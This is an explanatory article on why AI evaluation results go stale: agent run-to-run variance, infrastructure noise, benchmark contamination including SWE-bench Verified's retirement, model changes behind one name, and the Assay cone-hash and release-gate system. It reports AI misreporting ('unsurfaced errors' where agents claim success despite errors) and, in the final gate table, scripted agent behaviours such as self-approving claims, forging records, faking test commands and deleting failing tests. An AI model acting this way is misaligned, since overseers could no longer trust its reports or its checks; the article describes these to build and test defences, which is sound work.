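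*AgentAssay* (2026) applies sequential testing to AI agents, which can reduce the number of runs needed. After each run, the tester compares how likely the results so far would be under two possible failure rates, and stops when they would be much more likely under one rate than the other. With rates of 5% and 30% and about a 5% risk of error either way, the shop could stop after ten straight passes or two straight failures, but mixed results would take more runs.

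Following such a rule can mean reporting no result. Ding and colleagues planned an extension of their study in which the reference solution to every eligible task had to pass three baseline runs. The reference solution to one task crashed in one of its three runs. Because they had not planned in advance for rerunning the solution or dropping the task, they reported the extension as inconclusive.

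### When the agent varies as well

Coding benchmarks have another source of variation, because an agent may write different code each time it attempts a task. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) distinguishes this from a test whose result changes on the same code. To measure only the second effect, Ding and colleagues took stored code from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experiment in which a coding agent repeatedly modified itself. They graded 1,929 pieces of work three times with four processor cores and three times with a quarter of a core. Only two received inconsistent results.

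The agents themselves vary much more. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), two attempts by the same agent had the same outcome on only 80% to 88% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, depending on the model. The two studies used different benchmarks and models, but the gap is large enough that most of the variation probably came from the agents.

Ding and colleagues also found 23 pieces of work whose new results were the same in all six runs but differed from the original record. Seven differed because somebody had revised the list of required tests, and nine because their tests needed a web page that the isolated machines couldn't reach. The researchers could not explain the other seven differences, which did not recur on a second machine. Repeating a check on one machine can therefore give consistent results that depend on that machine.

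*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much a benchmark score changes because agents behave differently from run to run. The researchers tested three models with two sets of tools and two settings for randomness, running each combination ten times on 500 tasks. For each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model to always choose the most likely next piece of text did not remove the variation. A new model that scores two or three points higher in a single run may therefore be no better.

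An average also doesn't show how consistent an agent is. One of the agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. A claim that "the agent can solve this task" could be based on any of these standards. A stronger model in the same study was more consistent (its three figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%), so the gaps may be smaller for today's best models.

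### Memory, time limits and hardware

An agent's score can depend on the machine it runs on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, under six resource settings. Under the strictest setting, the system stopped a task as soon as it used more than the recommended memory. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of tasks under this setting and 0.5% with no limit, and the score was 6 points higher with no limit.

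Fewer crashes explain only part of the increase in score. Tripling the resources cut infrastructure errors to 2.1% but had no clear effect on the score, since most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4 points, because the agent could use methods that needed a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models installed several large packages and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others coded the mathematics themselves and stayed within the limit. The memory setting can therefore change which of two models scores higher.

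The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, an older benchmark of repairs to real projects, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, possibly because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but did not measure this. The company advises readers to be sceptical of differences below 3 points unless the test conditions are known to match.

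Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to set new limits. For version 4.0, they ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that did not affect the scores, including a time limit of eight hours for every task. They also repaired 19 tasks that were flaky or badly specified.

### Recording a check that varies

If a check always gives the same result, the record needs only one run and its output. If the result can vary, the record also needs the number of runs, every outcome and the decision rule. Otherwise "passed" could mean one pass out of one or one out of six. The shop's record might show that the payment test ran 20 times on two machines, passed 19 times and timed out once, and that a rule set beforehand allowed two failures. It should also list any quarantined tests, the time and machine for each run, and the limits on memory and time.

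An agent's summary can't replace this record. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* uses the term "unsurfaced errors" for cases where an agent's tool output contains errors but the agent's summary omits them and reports success.

If the record also keeps the code that the agent produced, the agent may not have to repeat the task when the check later changes. Terminal-Bench now uses three-part version numbers to tell users what to do with old results. When the first number changes, for example because of new memory limits, agents must attempt the tasks again. When the second changes, the grading has changed, and users can regrade the stored work. When only the third changes, for example after an edit to the documentation, the old results still count.

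## Evaluation results after questions leak or the model changes

Even a carefully measured and fully documented benchmark score can support weaker conclusions a year later. The questions may have leaked into training data or sources the model can search, which makes a right answer weaker evidence of skill. The developer may have replaced the model but kept its name. Or users may have started asking the system for different things.

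### How answers reach a model

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data or the model can access them during the test. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a search tool for web-scale training text, traced leaked questions back to their sources. Some benchmark makers had taken their questions from the web. Other questions spread after publication, when quiz sites and newer benchmarks reused them or blogs and papers quoted them as examples. A few matched a web page by coincidence. Most of the matching texts also contained the answer.

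A model that can work out 60% of a benchmark's questions and has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of them will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 68%. Nobody can tell from the score alone that it didn't work out all 68%, but on new questions it will score only 60%.

Memorised answers don't always raise the score, and the effect can appear late. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), researchers put five copies of test sets into an early stage of training. The contaminated models' scores jumped, then sank to the level of uncontaminated models as training continued. After fine-tuning, the further training that prepares a model for particular tasks, a gap of more than 2% opened up in all but one case. A finding of no inflation before fine-tuning may therefore not hold for the finished product.

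A model that can search the web can find leaked answers during a test, even if it hasn't memorised them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran research agents on six sets of medical questions and read what the agents found. On MedMCQA, an older set that exam-preparation sites have copied widely, the main agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got 97.5% of these right, compared with 84.4% of those where its searches returned only links related to the benchmark. A commercial agent, Gemini Deep Research, opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another set.

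The effect on total scores was smaller, at most 4%, partly because the agents would have answered many of the questions with leaked answers correctly anyway. The estimate assumes that these questions were about as hard as the others. But this kind of contamination can affect even a model whose training ended before anyone wrote the benchmark. If somebody posts the answers on a forum next month, the same model with the same search tool may score higher than it does today.

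### Detecting contamination

Testers have several ways to look for leaked questions, and each has a blind spot.

| Method | What the tester does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap search | Searches the training data for the benchmark's wording | Paraphrases, and any model whose training data is secret |
| Canary string | Puts a unique marker in the benchmark's files and later checks whether a model can reproduce it | Copies that omit the marker, and benchmarks published without one |
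| Cutoff comparison | Compares scores on questions from before and after the end of the training data | Leaks that don't help with questions worded differently from the source |
| Look-alike test | Compares scores on the original questions and on reworded or newly written ones | Leaked copies of the reworded questions |
| Memorisation probe | Asks the model for details that the prompt doesn't contain | Memories that the prompts fail to bring out |

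Few outsiders can run an overlap search, because most developers keep their training data secret. A canary string also lets developers find and remove benchmark files before training. But according to *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), this depends on developers' cooperation, and a developer who wants a higher score can ignore the string.

The cutoff comparison needs no access to the training data. If a model does worse on questions that appeared after its training data ends, the older questions may have leaked. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) showed how much the result depends on how the questions are written. A language model turned theorems from scientific papers into 1,643 multi-step reasoning problems. Eight models did slightly better on problems from papers published after their cutoffs, by 2.2 percentage points on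 average. The researchers then blanked out words in abstracts of scientific papers and asked models to fill them in. Most of these scores fell after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points in one group of three models and 0.7 to 2.3 points in another.

The models had probably seen many of the older papers, but this helped them more with recalling a sentence than with working through a new problem. In LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, scores drop clearly on problems published after a model's training cutoff, but rewriting the problems also removed that drop. The lack of a drop therefore doesn't show that the source material was missing from the training data.

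Scores can also drop on newer questions without a leak, because those questions may be harder or cover other topics. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites an experiment in which a program could tell older texts from newer ones by topic and style, without querying the model under test. The comparison is also limited for the newest models, because few questions date from after their cutoff. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, found no drop in 14 of 15 models, but it had only three questions from after GPT-5.4's cutoff.

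Forecasting questions suit the method better because a model's training data can include news of how an event turned out. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models were 5 to 26 points more accurate on questions whose answers became known before their training cutoffs.

Look-alike tests compare a model's performance on two versions of a question. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, first tried this on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Models trained on the original test questions scored 19 points higher on them than on paraphrases, after a correction for how hard the paraphrases were. The correction mattered because, on one benchmark, clean models also scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, whose answer options were harder for all models. The test did not detect models trained on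 the paraphrases themselves, but a third set of newly written questions did.

Xiao and Cheng then compared the rankings of 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions, and no model moved more than three places. If contamination raises every model's score by a similar amount, the claim that model A beats model B can stay valid long after a score of 80% has stopped reflecting model A's ability. However, the 47 models are from Llama 3's generation or earlier, and developers since then may have differed more in how they filtered their data or trained on benchmark-like tasks.

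Even a good detector can only find leaks that have already happened. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that none of the methods can certify that a benchmark will stay clean. A verdict of "not contaminated" therefore applies only to the model tested and, if that model can search the web, to the web as it was on the day of the test.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether coding agents can fix real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests grade its work. Some of the original tasks were impossible to solve, so OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of them and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Developers then reported scores on it for most major models.

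On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised others to do the same. It gave two reasons, faulty tests and leaked answers, and investigated them separately.

OpenAI looked for faulty tests in the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The review found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, one task's tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

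The 59.4% figure applies only to a set of tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them. It corresponds to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%. An agent that failed all of these and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so there was little room left to measure honest progress.

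To look for leaked answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had been given the correct repair for each task and had 15 turns to get the other model to produce details that model had not been given. A second judge model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced original repairs or exact details of task descriptions for some tasks. Gemini output the new code and the line numbers of the change when given only a task's identifier.

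This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not publish how many or how much this had raised their scores. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring how often leakage occurs. They had human experts reveal each task description bit by bit and judge what a model added from memory. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of tasks and recalled parts of the actual repair or its tests on more than 18%.

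Chen and colleagues then disguised the projects by renaming files and functions, reordering definitions, and rewriting some of the code without changing what it did. A translation layer converted the names in the agent's commands back to the originals. Across four models, the share of solved tasks fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming caused most of the drop. In one Django task, the agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

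As a control, Chen and colleagues applied the same disguise to 110 tasks that were newer than one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disulguise, but with so few solved tasks, the control could easily have missed a moderate drop. The experiment also doesn't separate memory of the benchmark from general familiarity with Django, one of the most widely used Python projects. That familiarity would help an agent with real work on Django, but not with a company's private code.

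The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the task never mentions, a good programmer's fix can fail while a model that has memorized the original fix passes. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's written reasoning stated that Django had added it around version 4.1. Among the top-ranked models, a higher score could therefore reflect better recall of the original fixes.

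The overly strict tests were there from the beginning, so they also lowered scores in 2024, but the effect of leakage depends on when and how a developer trained the model. The repairs had been public for years, and later training data could also include the benchmark itself and discussions of it. A score of 60% may therefore be better evidence of an early model's ability than of a later one's.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites another kind of leak in SWE-bench. In one study, about a third of the successful repairs were for tasks whose description or comments already contained the solution, which a model could copy even with no memory of the benchmark.

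OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on 8 July, four and a half months later, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was unusable.

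Some of these faults lower scores and others raise them. The most common problem the human reviewers found, in 9.4% of all tasks, was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete repairs could pass. The best models' scores on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. February's recommendation was a mistake that a later check uncovered. It did not go stale in the strict sense, since the broken tasks were already there.

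### Renewing the questions

One remedy for leaked questions is to keep writing new ones. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) automates this for repairs to Python projects. Its program searches popular projects for defect reports resolved with a code change and new tests. As in *BeyondSWE*, an agent then rebuilds the environment from before the repair, and repeated test runs screen out unsuitable tasks. The installer can use only package versions that existed at the time of the old code, which avoids the trouble with newer packages.

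The first release of SWE-bench-Live had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, all based on bug reports from January 2024 or later. According to SWE-bench-Live (2025), an update in June 2025 brought it to 1,565 tasks from 164 projects, and its maintainers planned to add more every month. But for a model whose training data runs to 2026, a bug report from early 2024 is no fresher than the original SWE-bench, so users still have to compare each task's date with each model's cutoff.

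Zhang and colleagues ran the same agent and model, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on both benchmarks with the same settings. It solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.25% of SWE-bench-Live. Leaked answers may not explain the whole difference, because the tasks were also chosen differently. Experts had removed unclear tasks from Verified, whereas a program selected the tasks in SWE-bench-Live, which come from many more projects.

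A comparison within SWE-bench-Live gives a better idea of the effect of familiarity. The agent solved 22.96% of tasks from projects that also appear in the original SWE-bench and 18.89% of tasks from other projects, even though the other projects were smaller and had fewer files. Contamination would be expected to produce a difference in this direction, but 4 points is far less than 24. Only 216 tasks came from the familiar projects, so chance could also explain the difference.

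Replacing questions makes scores hard to compare over time. If a model scores 50% on the spring questions and its successor scores 55% on the autumn questions, the autumn questions may just be easier. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests how models handle evidence that conflicts with what they learned, recommends rerunning a fixed set of old questions to measure change on the same material and reporting results on new questions separately.

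Even corrections to old questions can change a score considerably. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) repaired a two-year-old benchmark of office tasks and ran GPT-4 on both versions. The score rose from 49% to 57%. The repairs changed the wording or expected result of only 8% of tasks, and the grading of some others. Without this test, someone comparing a 2026 score with one from 2024 would have credited better models with a gain that came partly from the repairs.

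When a benchmark changes, *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends running the same models, called anchors, on both versions, as *WorkBench Revisited* did. One anchor shows how much its own score changed, but other models' scores may change by different amounts.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared seven systems' results on two versions of the time horizon, a measure by the research organisation METR that expresses a system's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. On a logarithmic scale, the line relating old results to new ones had a slope of 1.206. If one system's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was therefore about 2.3 times as long on the new one (2 to the power of 1.206). Multiplying all the old results by the same factor would not have converted them correctly. Because the comparison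 covered only seven systems, the range of plausible slopes was wide, from 1.02 to 1.39.

### Models that change behind one name

Anchors work only if the old model is still available and still behaves the same way. A developer can store a Docker image, but most leading models run on their makers' servers, and users reach them by name. Some names include a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 and claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219, which Zhang and colleagues recorded using in their tests. But a provider can point an alias such as "gpt-4o" at a newer version, just as a Docker tag can be moved to a newer image.

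A dated model name protects against this kind of replacement but not against withdrawal. Once a provider retires a version, nobody outside the company can repeat the test. Withdrawal can also be sudden, as when Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 soon after its release in 2026, though it later restored access. During such a gap, a stored score belongs to a model that users cannot access.

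*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known study of how a model can change while keeping the same name. It tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. The share of prime numbers that the model recognised as prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took these results as proof that GPT-4 had become worse.

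The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the tests did not show this. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering "prime" and none by always answering "not prime". When they tried numbers that were not prime, the March version mostly guessed "prime" and the June version mostly guessed "not prime". The June version also put formatting marks around its code, and programs with these marks were counted as failures without any check of whether the code was right. In a later version of the study, which used both prime and non-prime numbers, accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June.

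The first results were poor evidence that GPT-4 had lost ability, but its behaviour had changed. If the online shop had a tool that ran GPT-4's programs exactly as they arrived, the formatting marks would have broken it in June, even if every program was correct. A claim about what a model can do can therefore go stale at a different time from a claim that a product using it works.

One model name can also cover several models at once. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, safety filters detect questions about cybersecurity and biology and send many of them to less capable models. In most Claude applications, Opus 4.8 answers the flagged cybersecurity questions and Opus 5 answers the biology ones. Customers who connect their own programs must set up this fallback themselves. A biology score can therefore depend on the filter as well as on Fable 5.2, and two customers who use the same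 model name may get answers from different models.

Changes to a model's filters can also affect evaluation results. Anthropic announced an update to the biology filter of an earlier model, Fable 5, that greatly reduced the number of harmless questions it flagged. After such an update, more biology questions reach the stronger model, even though the model and its name stay the same. A hospital that tested the service before the update would have measured a different mixture of answers.

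The system prompt (the standing text that an application adds before each conversation) and the scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and passes their results back) can affect an evaluation result as much as the model itself. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environment and length limits for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that scores rose significantly, so the group gave its implementation a new major version number, reran key models, and removed the older results from its default chart.

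Epoch AI's page also shows how small differences accumulate between laboratories that report a score on "the same" benchmark. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the others do not run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the case that Epoch AI checked, leaving out the 16 tasks only lowered GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. Network access and the project's later history could matter more, because an agent could use either to look up the original repair. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the later history.

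A user who cannot see such changes can watch for their effects by asking a fixed set of questions at regular intervals. Suppose the shop uses an AI assistant for customer support and asks it the same 200 questions every week. If the assistant normally gets 90% right, each weekly score has a standard error of about 2.1 points from chance (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 200). If the shop treats two weeks as separate samples, their scores would have to differ by about 6 points before it could be reasonably confident of a change.

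Comparing the answers question by question is more sensitive. Suppose that 12 answers have gone from right to wrong since last week and 2 from wrong to right, a net loss of 5 points. If nothing had changed, either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. But weekly comparisons will produce a few such splits a decade by chance, so it makes sense to rerun the questions before blaming the provider. Changes in memory or server speed can also change an agent's score.

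The shop should include questions whose correct answers differ, to avoid the fault in the prime-number test, and should keep them off the public web. A fixed set can still miss a change that affects only topics it doesn't cover. For example, a stricter filter for chemistry questions would not affect the answers to 200 questions about deliveries.

### New users and new data

A test can become less relevant even when the assistant, its instructions and the test questions stay the same. Suppose the shop's original test contained 800 questions about deliveries and 200 about refunds. The assistant got 95% of the delivery questions and 70% of the refund questions right, or 90% overall. After the shop starts selling in Japan, many parcels arrive late and refunds grow to 60% of all questions. The assistant is as good as before at each kind of question, but it now answers only 80% of them correctly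 overall (0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70).

Rerunning the original test would again give about 90%, because it still contains the old mixture of questions. Rerunning the tests on the rounding function in the payments code, by contrast, would reveal any change they covered. To get a current score, the shop must collect a sample of recent questions and have somebody grade the answers. If it has kept separate scores for deliveries and refunds, it can also estimate the overall score quickly by weighting them by the new proportions.

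The correct answers can change as well. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, an assistant that says "30 days" becomes wrong even though its behaviour hasn't changed. The old test would mark that answer as correct until somebody updated the answer key.

The University of Michigan's hospital had to switch off a program that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, after the COVID-19 pandemic changed the hospital's mix of patients and the program began to raise false alarms. Finlayson and colleagues described the case in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021.

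Some agents also change because they keep notes from one task to the next. Mirto and colleagues list memory, updates and changing workflows among the reasons an agent's behaviour can drift after testing. If the shop's assistant remembers earlier conversations, the version that customers use in December has read thousands of messages that the tested version had not, even if its maker has changed nothing.

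### Why "the best AI" needs a date

Claims about the state of AI in general go stale even faster, because a single new model can overturn them. One example is the claim that a benchmark is hard for current models. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, selected questions on which the models available on 24 August 2026 would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on its public list scored above that range, and the best scored 91.6%. The questions still separated strong models from weak ones, but they were no longer hard for the best models.

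The Remote Labor Index shows a larger change. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as design or data work, with results at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, more than 16 times as much. The same table gives 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, so one release nearly doubled the highest of these scores.

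The sentence "in October 2025, the best agent tested completed 2.5% of the projects" is still true. "AI agents fail at almost all freelance work" was a fair summary of the same evidence at the time, but a company that plans its staffing around it today would be badly wrong. The new figure of 41.3% needs its conditions stated as well as its date, because Anthropic measured it with the model set to high effort, and a customer who chooses a cheaper setting may get worse results.

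## Tying a claim to the code it depends on

A program can often detect that a claim about code has gone stale by storing a content hash of the relevant code with the claim and checking later whether the hash has changed. The difficulty is choosing which code to hash. Monday's claim about the payments module depends on the payments files and on the rounding function in another folder, but not on the search page. If the program hashed only the payments files, it would miss Tuesday's edit to the rounding function, and if it hashed the whole repository, it would mark the claim stale after any edit, even one to the search page.

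### Older ways to decide what to redo

Doyle's *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (1977) describes how a reasoning program can revise its beliefs. The program stores a justification with each belief, such as the other beliefs that support it. When a belief changes, the program follows these links to recheck whether each dependent belief still has support. Suppose it believes that a parcel will arrive on Friday because the van left on Wednesday and the trip takes two days. If it learns that the van never left, it drops the belief about Friday and keeps the beliefs that don't depend on the van. Doyle later pointed out that the method isn't limited to beliefs, since it only needs a record of what a program computed from what. It can therefore apply to test results, which are computed from the code being tested.

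Software testers developed a similar idea called regression test selection, rerunning only the tests that a change could affect. *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) presents an algorithm that uses a record of the path each test takes through a program. After a change, the algorithm follows the old and new versions in parallel. Where it meets a statement that differs, it selects every test that reached that point. One example in the paper is a procedure that averages the numbers in a file. It has three tests: an empty file, a negative number that should cause an error, and the numbers 1, 2 and 3. If a programmer edits the error statement, only the test with the negative number has to run again. If the programmer instead edits the statement after the loop that reads the numbers, only the other two do.

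Rothermel and Harrold call a selection method safe if it picks every existing test that can expose a fault in the new version. They proved that their method is safe under certain conditions. One condition is that no test is obsolete, meaning that every test's input and expected output are still right for the new version. A test that still expects the shop's old 30-day return period would break this condition.

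Build systems, which turn source files into finished programs, save work in a similar way by reusing results whose inputs haven't changed. The classic tool, make, repeats a step if an input file is newer than the output. Other build systems store a hash of each input and repeat the step only if a hash differs. *Build Systems à la Carte* (Mokhov, Mitchell and Peyton Jones, 2020) presents a framework for comparing such designs. It defines a build system as minimal if it runs each task at most once per build, and only if the task depends, directly or indirectly, on an input that has changed.

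In Assay, Tiwari and colleagues applied the build-system approach to verified claims. A claim's evidence corresponds to a stored build result, and the code the claim depends on corresponds to the build's inputs. Related systems track review findings (Alenezi's REVAL) and agents' notes (Hsu and colleagues' EA-Graph).

### How Assay computes a hash

Assay divides a repository into modules, which are directories down to a depth that the user can set. It gives each module m a content hash, h(m), computed from the paths and contents of its files. With H as the hash function, the formula is:

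h(m) = H(sorted list of (path of f, H(content of f)) for every file f in m)

Assay then looks for import statements, the lines that let one file use code from another. One module depends on another if any of its files imports a file from the other. A module's dependency cone is the module itself and every module reached by following its imports. If payments imports rounding and rounding imports a logging module, all three are in the cone of payments.

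A module's cone hash combines its own content hash with the cone hashes of the modules it imports directly. Those cone hashes already include the hashes of the modules below them, so Assay computes each one only once. This structure is called a Merkle tree.

Circular imports would break this calculation. If payments imports orders and orders imports payments, neither hash can come first. Assay therefore puts modules that can reach each other into one group and hashes the group as a unit. A module outside any circle forms a group of its own. For a group C, the cone hash ĥ(C) is:

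ĥ(C) = H(sorted list of (m, h(m)) for every module m in C ‖ sorted list of ĥ(D) for every group D that C imports directly)

The sign ‖ means that Assay joins the two lists before hashing them. Every module in a group gets the group's hash, because each member depends on all the others. The groups can't form a circle, since they would then be a single group, so Assay can start with the groups that import nothing and work upwards.

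When somebody records a claim, Assay stores the cone hash of every module the claim covers. The claim is fresh as long as all the stored hashes match the current ones, and stale otherwise.

Tiwari and colleagues prove two propositions about this rule. One is soundness, which means that a claim becomes stale if any module in its cone changes. A changed module has a new content hash, so its group has a new cone hash. That cone hash is an input to the hash of every group that imports the changed group, so the hashes change all the way up to the module that the claim covers. Adding an import changes the file that contains it, so the same argument applies.

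Minimality means that a claim stays fresh if nothing in its cone changes. The files contain the same imports as before, so the cone has the same members with the same contents, and the formula gives the same result. Both proofs assume that different contents never produce the same hash, which is safe with modern hash functions.

The minimality proof does not cover the unusual case where somebody adds a file with the same name as an outside package. An existing import may then start to refer to the new file. If it does, the cone gains a member even though none of its old members changed, and the claim goes stale. It should, because the program may now behave differently.

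Minimality also refers only to the text of the code, so renaming a variable triggers rechecks even though the tests would give the same results. Some build systems reduce this waste with early cutoff. If recompiling an edited file doesn't change its output, they skip the steps that use that output. Assay hashes the source files, so even editing a comment makes claims stale in every module that depends on the file.

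### An example with five modules

Suppose a project has five modules, each with its own claim that "tests pass". The module app imports api and util, api imports core, and docs imports nothing and is not imported by any module. A programmer then edits core. The table compares three choices of what to hash.

| Claim about | Hash of the whole repository | Hash of the module alone | Cone hash |
|---|---|---|---|
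| core | Stale | Stale | Stale |
| api | Stale | Fresh | Stale |
| app | Stale | Fresh | Stale |
| util | Stale | Fresh | Fresh |
| docs | Stale | Fresh | Fresh |

The repository hash makes all five claims stale, so somebody has to rerun the tests for util and docs unnecessarily. The module hash makes only the core claim stale, but the api and app claims should be stale too, because api uses core directly and app uses it through api. The cone hash makes exactly those three claims stale.

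Tiwari and colleagues define the blast radius of a change as the edited modules and every module that depends on them, directly or indirectly. They prove that these are exactly the modules whose cone hashes change. Before editing core, an agent can look up its blast radius to see how much the edit might break. After the edit, the same list shows which claims need new evidence.

### The cost on real projects

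Tiwari and colleagues compared the three choices on five public projects, with one claim per module. They treated random sets of 1 to 32 modules as edited, using 100 sets for each size. The table shows the results for four edited modules. Hashing the whole repository would have meant rechecking every claim each time.

| Project (language) | Modules | Claims rechecked with cone hash | Claims rechecked with module hash | Needed rechecks that the module hash missed |
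|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express (JavaScript) | 35 | 16.6% | 11.4% | 27.8% |
| Flask (Python) | 16 | 66.7% | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| Gin (Go) | 7 | 81.9% | 57.1% | 29.3% |
| Axum (Rust) | 90 | 66.3% | 4.4% | 67.6% |
| FastAPI (Python) | 195 | 7.9% | 2.1% | 22.7% |

On FastAPI, the cone hash required about 15 rechecks instead of 195, because FastAPI has many small example modules that all import one central package, and a random edit usually changes an example that nothing else uses. Axum's modules form long chains, so most sets of four edits affected much of the project.

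The last column probably understates how many rechecks the module hash missed. The cone hash required rechecking 66.3% of Axum's claims, and the module hash only 4.4%. Across all trials, the module hash therefore missed about 93% of the needed rechecks (61.9/66.3). The same calculation gives about 73% for FastAPI. The published figures are lower, probably because they average each trial's percentage, which gives an edit that affects no other module as much weight as one that affects nearly all of them.

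Picking modules at random may also understate how many claims the cone hash would require a team to recheck in practice. FastAPI's central package had 38 commits in 90 days, more than any other module, and an edit to it puts 177 of the 195 modules in the blast radius. Four random picks include this package about 2% of the time. A team that works mainly on the central package would have to recheck far more than 7.9% of its claims after a typical change.

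The experiment also can't show whether the cone hash misses anything. Tiwari and colleagues used the same import graph to compute the cones and to decide which rechecks were needed, so the cone hash was bound to get a perfect score. A recheck counted as "needed" if anything in the cone had changed, even though many of those tests would have passed again.

Computing the hashes is fast. For FastAPI's 1,142 files, Assay took about half a second at first and about a tenth of a second after an edit to one file, because it skips files whose size and modification time haven't changed.

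### A gate that checks the evidence

Assay also includes a release gate, an automatic check that refuses a release or code merge when required evidence is missing, stale or failed. It doesn't ask an AI model for a judgement. It reads a signed record of claims and works out what evidence a change needs from the size of its blast radius and the riskiest module inside it. The risk score of a module is:

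risk = ½ × min(1, commits in the last 90 days / 20) + ½ × min(1, number of modules that import it / 10)

FastAPI's tests directory had 18 commits and 41 modules that import it, which gives a score of 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95. At the lowest level, a change needs only passing tests for the edited modules. The next level requires passing tests for the whole blast radius. Above that, the gate also requires a scan for passwords and other secrets and an automatic check for likely mistakes. Assay also calls for a more critical review at this level. The highest level adds approval by a person. Tiwari and colleagues present the thresholds as a policy each team can change, and they did not test whether the scores predict defects.

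The test of the gate used 12 scenarios for a small Python project, with a script standing in for a coding agent. The gate refused nine and accepted the three with honest changes: a small edit with tests, an edit to a central module with all the extra checks, and a disputed change after a person had settled the dispute.

| What happened in the scenario | Why the gate refused |
|---|---|
| The agent supplied no evidence | Required evidence was missing |
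| It tested the edited module only | Evidence for the dependent modules was missing |
| It ran the tests before the edit | The evidence was stale |
| It approved its own claim | Somebody else has to approve a claim |
| It forged entries in the record | The signatures were invalid |
| It broke the code and recorded a real test run | The exit code showed a failure |
| It broke the code and used a fake test command | The evidence failed a plausibility check |
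| It broke the code and deleted the failing test | Fewer tests ran than before |
| A reviewer rejected its claim | The rejection still stood |

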